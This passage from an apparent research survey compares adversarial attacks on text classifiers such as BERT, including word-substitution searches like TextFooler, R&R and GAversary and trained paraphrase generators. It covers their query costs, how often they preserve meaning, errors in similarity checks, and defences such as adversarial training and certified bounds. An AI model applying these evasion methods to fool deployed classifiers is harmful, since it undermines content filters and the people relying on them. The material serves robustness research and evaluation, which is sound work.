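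The finished generator could also use fewer queries if an attacker who needs only one successful rewrite submitted them one at a time and stopped at the first success. On average, 19.6 of its 48 rewrites succeed, though reviews on which every rewrite fails would still require all 48 queries. If the average fell to 15 queries, the break-even point against the search based on TextFooler would drop from 816,000 reviews to about 88,000.

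A generator's advantage over word-level search should grow with text length, because word-level searches need more queries for longer texts. But Roth and colleagues trained mainly on texts of at most 32 tokens and tried none longer than 48, so the reduction in queries for whole articles is hypothetical.

For people who run the victim model themselves, computing time matters more than the number of queries. Training the T5 paraphraser took between 4 and 64 hours on one graphics card. TextFooler takes about 0.45 seconds per film review, according to *R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021), so it could attack about 32,000 reviews in the time of the shortest training run. The experiments used different hardware and settings, so this comparison is rough.

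Word-level attacks can also work with few queries when the victim returns only a label, but text quality suffers. *LBA* (2026) describes such an attack and uses GPT-4o to assess the results. With the smallest query budget, its altered film reviews scored 66.2 percent on a measure related to preserved meaning and 38.0 percent on fluency, the best scores among the five label-only attacks in that test. Prompting a language model to rewrite the text is another option that needs no training queries.

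### Do word-level edits keep the meaning?

When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they had two native English speakers judge 100 sentences per task. To assess meaning, the judges rated each altered sentence as similar to its original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues consider this kind of question too lenient, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words.

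Morris and colleagues instead showed crowd workers both versions with the differences highlighted. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both well below 4, which meant "agree".

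An automatic checker also found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's examples and 32 percent of the genetic attack's. For instance, TextFooler changed "a grating, emaciated flick" to "a grates, lanky flick".

Morris and colleagues then reran TextFooler with a grammar checker and similarity thresholds based on human ratings. On film reviews, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18, while the success rate fell from 86.6 to 10.6 percent. Across five datasets, success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Dropping only the stricter limit on word similarity raised the success rate on film reviews to 52.9 percent, so much of TextFooler's success had depended on loosely related words.

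Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) were even more critical in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Crowd workers rated 100 individual replacements from each of four attacks, reading each one within a short piece of the surrounding text. A replacement counted as valid if its average score was at least 5 out of 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that it preserved the meaning. Of TextFooler's replacements, 24 percent were valid, compared with 13 percent for PWWS (which takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet), 7 percent for BERT-Attack and 3 percent for BAE.

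An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every replacement is valid. If each replacement is valid with probability p, an attack with i replacements is valid with probability pⁱ. For TextFooler, p is 24 percent, which gives about 6 percent for two replacements and 1.4 percent for three. Averaging over the number of words the attacks changed, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96 to 99 percent of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

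The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the replacements aren't, but argue that the formula still overestimates how many attacks are entirely valid, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence as more of it changes. The formula could also underestimate that number if good replacements cluster in certain texts, for example because the words in those texts have many true synonyms.

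Word-level edits can replace a word with a synonym for the wrong sense, as Chiang and Lee (2022) show in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym for "recommend", but not in the sense used in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements that the word-substitution attack PWWS had made in news items. Only about 20 percent matched the sense of the original word, while 75 percent came from a different sense. A program identified the senses, so some of these classifications may be wrong.

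The counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler uses did no better by this standard. Chiang and Lee found an average of only 0.22 synonyms with the right sense among a word's 30 nearest neighbours. They count a word as a synonym only if WordNet lists it, which probably excludes some acceptable replacements.

Word-level edits preserve a review's correct label much more often than its exact meaning. In the large study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants correctly labeled 71.9 percent of reviews altered by nine word-level attacks, about 17 percentage points less than for unaltered reviews. For four of the attacks, including TextFooler, accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy on the originals. These results are compatible with Hauser and colleagues' estimate, since a clumsy replacement can change what a complaint is about without turning it into praise.

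The adversarial texts looked less natural than the originals. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.3 percent of them, but only 21.4 percent of the originals. Changing more words made a review more suspicious and less clear but did not affect how often people gave it the correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only English reviews of up to 50 words. None of the trained generators in the table has had a human test of this size.

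### Why success and validity rates cannot simply be multiplied

An attack's success rate is a percentage of originals, but its label-preservation rate is a percentage of successful rewrites. Since a generator can produce many rewrites of one original, the two rates can't simply be multiplied. If an attack succeeds on 80 percent of originals, and people find that 60 percent of its successful rewrites keep their label, it doesn't follow that 48 percent of originals have a successful rewrite that keeps its label.

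The table gives three invented outcomes for 100 originals. The attack succeeds on 80 originals in each outcome, and 60 percent of the successful rewrites are faithful.

| How the faithful rewrites are distributed | Successful rewrites | Faithful rewrites | Originals with at least one faithful rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the ten rewrites of every original | 800 | 480 | 80 |
| All ten rewrites of 48 originals, none of the other 32 | 800 | 480 | 48 |
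| All 45 rewrites of 20 originals, none of the ten rewrites of each of the other 60 | 1,500 | 900 | 20 |

The true figure could therefore be 80, 48 or 20 percent. To find it, researchers would have to report for each original whether any successful rewrite was faithful. The product of the two rates at best estimates the share of originals for which a randomly chosen successful rewrite would be faithful.

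TextAttack returns one text per original, which avoids this problem. But the two rates must still come from comparable originals, and Roth and colleagues' judges saw only originals on which both the generator and the word-level attack had succeeded. A search that stops at an unfaithful text might also have found a faithful one if it had continued. The product of the two rates therefore isn't a reliable measure of how vulnerable the victim is.

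Rejection rates also need careful interpretation. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used 14 attack methods, including both word-level edits and sentence rewriting, to build a test set. It reports that around 90 percent of the generated examples were invalid or ambiguous. But its selection process also discards texts that fail to fool two other models, a test that doesn't measure whether the meaning changed.

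### When the check makes the mistake

Attacks usually rely on a second model to check whether an altered text keeps its meaning, and that model can also make mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) is named for altered texts that fool this second model. In one example, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down". The victim, an NLI model, correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, but the similarity model used as the check missed the change in meaning. An automatic count would therefore wrongly record an error by the victim.

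Morris measured how easily this happens by attacking the similarity models directly. Each attack replaced at least three words with antonyms and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above a threshold. For comparison, Morris attacked ordinary classifiers with synonyms, using the same similarity models as checks. Morris repeated both attacks at many thresholds.

Attacks on the classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on the similarity models. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, was a better check than BERTScore for all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the victim model.

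That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which compares how often two different searches succeed and does not measure how many of an attack's successes are invalid. Replacing words with antonyms is also only one way to exploit a similarity model, and it does not always reverse the meaning. One of Morris's examples changes "please those who love movies" to "displease those who hate movies", and the two replacements partly cancel out.

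A trained generator should be more prone to this problem than a word-level search. In 20 epochs, Roth and colleagues' checks would assess more than three million rewrites, and whenever they wrongly passed one, training would make similar rewrites more likely. A generator that had learned to describe job cuts as something a company "will benefit from" could then describe other bad news the same way. A word-level search also tends to select texts that the checks wrongly pass, because it tries many versions and keeps one that passes, but it starts afresh with each text.

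Word-level attacks can more easily make such errors when a language model suggests the replacements than when the replacements come from a list of close synonyms. Roth and colleagues' judges assessed an attack that used a language model, so a synonym-based attack might have preserved more labels.

Better checks and human review can reduce the problem for both approaches. *SPARTA* (2025) combines a similarity threshold with language-model scores, but notes that the reliability of such scores is still an open question. A check that the generator never trained against would be especially useful for testing its final output, because the generator could not have learned that check's errors.

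People can review the final texts, but not millions of rewrites during training. If 59 percent of successful rewrites keep their label, reviewers have to read about 1,700 to collect 1,000 usable ones. A generator's errors may be easier to spot than a search's, which can be different in every text. Someone who reads a few dozen of the generator's rewrites will notice a stock phrase such as "but there is something".

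### R&R and GAversary

Some newer word-level methods are designed to produce better texts, not just to fool the victim model more often. R&R, short for "rewrite and rollback", usually masks three neighbouring words and has BERT suggest two, three or four words to replace them. Unlike TextFooler, it can therefore change short phrases and the length of the sentence. It favours suggestions that bring the sentence's meaning closer to the original.

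R&R judges each new version by a score C with three penalties: for text that is less fluent than the original, for similarity below 0.95, and for failing to fool the victim. It always accepts a version with a higher score and accepts a worse one with probability

α = exp(C(new) − C(old))

A fall in similarity from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers the score by one point, so R&R would accept it 37 percent of the time if nothing else changed. This lets the search pass through slightly worse sentences on the way to better ones, which a greedy search can't do. Every ten steps, R&R also undoes any unneeded edits in the sentences that already fool the victim.

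Xu and colleagues counted a text as a success only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.95. Against a BERT classifier of film reviews, R&R succeeded 63.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.4 percent for CLARE and 26.0 percent for TextFooler. In a review that called the film "pure junk", R&R changed only "the impressive cast list" to "this impressive cast list", and the prediction switched from negative to positive.

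Crowd workers judged whether each of 100 texts per attack still belonged to the same class as its original. "Yes" counted as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.

| Attack | News topics | Film reviews | Question types | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| CLARE | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| R&R | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

R&R kept labels well but did not have the best score on film reviews or hate speech. Xu and colleagues say it preserved at least 76 percent of labels, but a score of 0.76 can include many "not sure" answers. The workers also knew which class they were supposed to confirm, which may have made them more likely to agree.

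R&R's improvement came with a longer running time of 15.8 seconds per film review, about 35 times that of TextFooler. It works on 50 copies of a text for up to 200 steps, so it could use 10,000 queries, not counting the rollbacks. The time a trained generator saves would offset its training time much sooner against a search like this than against TextFooler.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) introduces GAversary, a genetic attack that does less to address the criticism. GAversary combines and mutates sets of word replacements, choosing new words whose embeddings fit the surrounding words. It does not require a minimum similarity to the original text.

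| Attack on BERT, film reviews | Accuracy left | Words changed | Similarity | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | – | – | – |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 0.87 | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 0.85 | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 0.84 | 133 |

GAversary did the most damage but also changed the most words. Its similarity score is only slightly lower than the others', but Singh and colleagues did not ask people whether the altered texts kept their original labels. They found that all three attacks replaced names and abbreviations, swapping Melbourne for other Australian cities, for example. GAversary also sometimes changed "the" to "per", although it is designed to leave such common words unchanged.

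Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary for security tests where finding weaknesses matters more than keeping the text faithful to the original. Unless a person checks the rewrites, though, these tests can't distinguish a weakness in the classifier from a change in the correct label.

### Stress tests, training data and formal guarantees

Word-level edits are useful for diagnosing a specific error. In an example from Morris and colleagues' stricter attack, a reviewer advises readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack instead. Changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive, and the cause is clear because nothing else changed. A rewrite changes many things at once, which makes the error harder to trace, but it can reveal weaknesses to new sentence structures that word replacements never test. A trained generator's outputs can also be used to find phrases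 that cause the victim model to misclassify many texts.

More examples do not necessarily improve adversarial training. Morris and colleagues used the same 9,595 film reviews to generate 7,382 adversarial examples with TextFooler and 825 with the stricter version. Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy, while training on the stricter examples slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust on average over five random seeds.

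Hauser and colleagues had more success with a method that needs less computation and doesn't run an attack. During training, they replaced important words with random neighbours from the embedding space. This lowered TextFooler's success rate on news items from 85.0 to 52.4 percent. They then had the classifier combine its scores for eight randomly altered versions of each text, which lowered the rate to 3.9 percent. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point.

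This defence works because the defender knows roughly which replacements to expect. It would not prepare a classifier for reordered or restructured sentences, so a defender worried about paraphrases still needs to train on rewrites. Training on TPRL's rewrites gave modest protection against paraphrases.

Another advantage of word-level edits is that they can be limited to a fixed list, so a defender can sometimes prove that no permitted combination of edits changes the classifier's answer. Suppose a simple sentiment classifier adds up word weights and labels a review negative if the total is below zero. The table gives invented weights for the review line about contrived situations.

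| Word | Original weight | Highest weight among permitted replacements |
|---|---|---|
| "contrived" | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| "estranged" | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| "totally" | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| All other words, which stay fixed | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total | −3.2 | −0.8 |

Even the worst combination leaves the total below zero, so every permitted version gets the label "negative". The defender needs only the highest weight for each word and doesn't have to test the combinations. *Interval bound propagation* extends this idea to neural networks by calculating a range of possible values at each layer. The ranges tend to become wider than necessary, so the method may fail to prove that a text is safe even when no attack exists. Hauser and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such methods did not yet scale to large models and datasets.

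A guarantee that word-level edits won't change a classifier's label relies on a list of allowed replacements. Whole-sentence rewriting has no comparable list, because no program can enumerate every sentence that means the same as the original. Even for word-level edits, the guarantee is useful only to the extent that the listed replacements preserve meaning. If the list allows "riveting" to become "baffling", a classifier with a guarantee for a positive film review must still label the review positive after that change.
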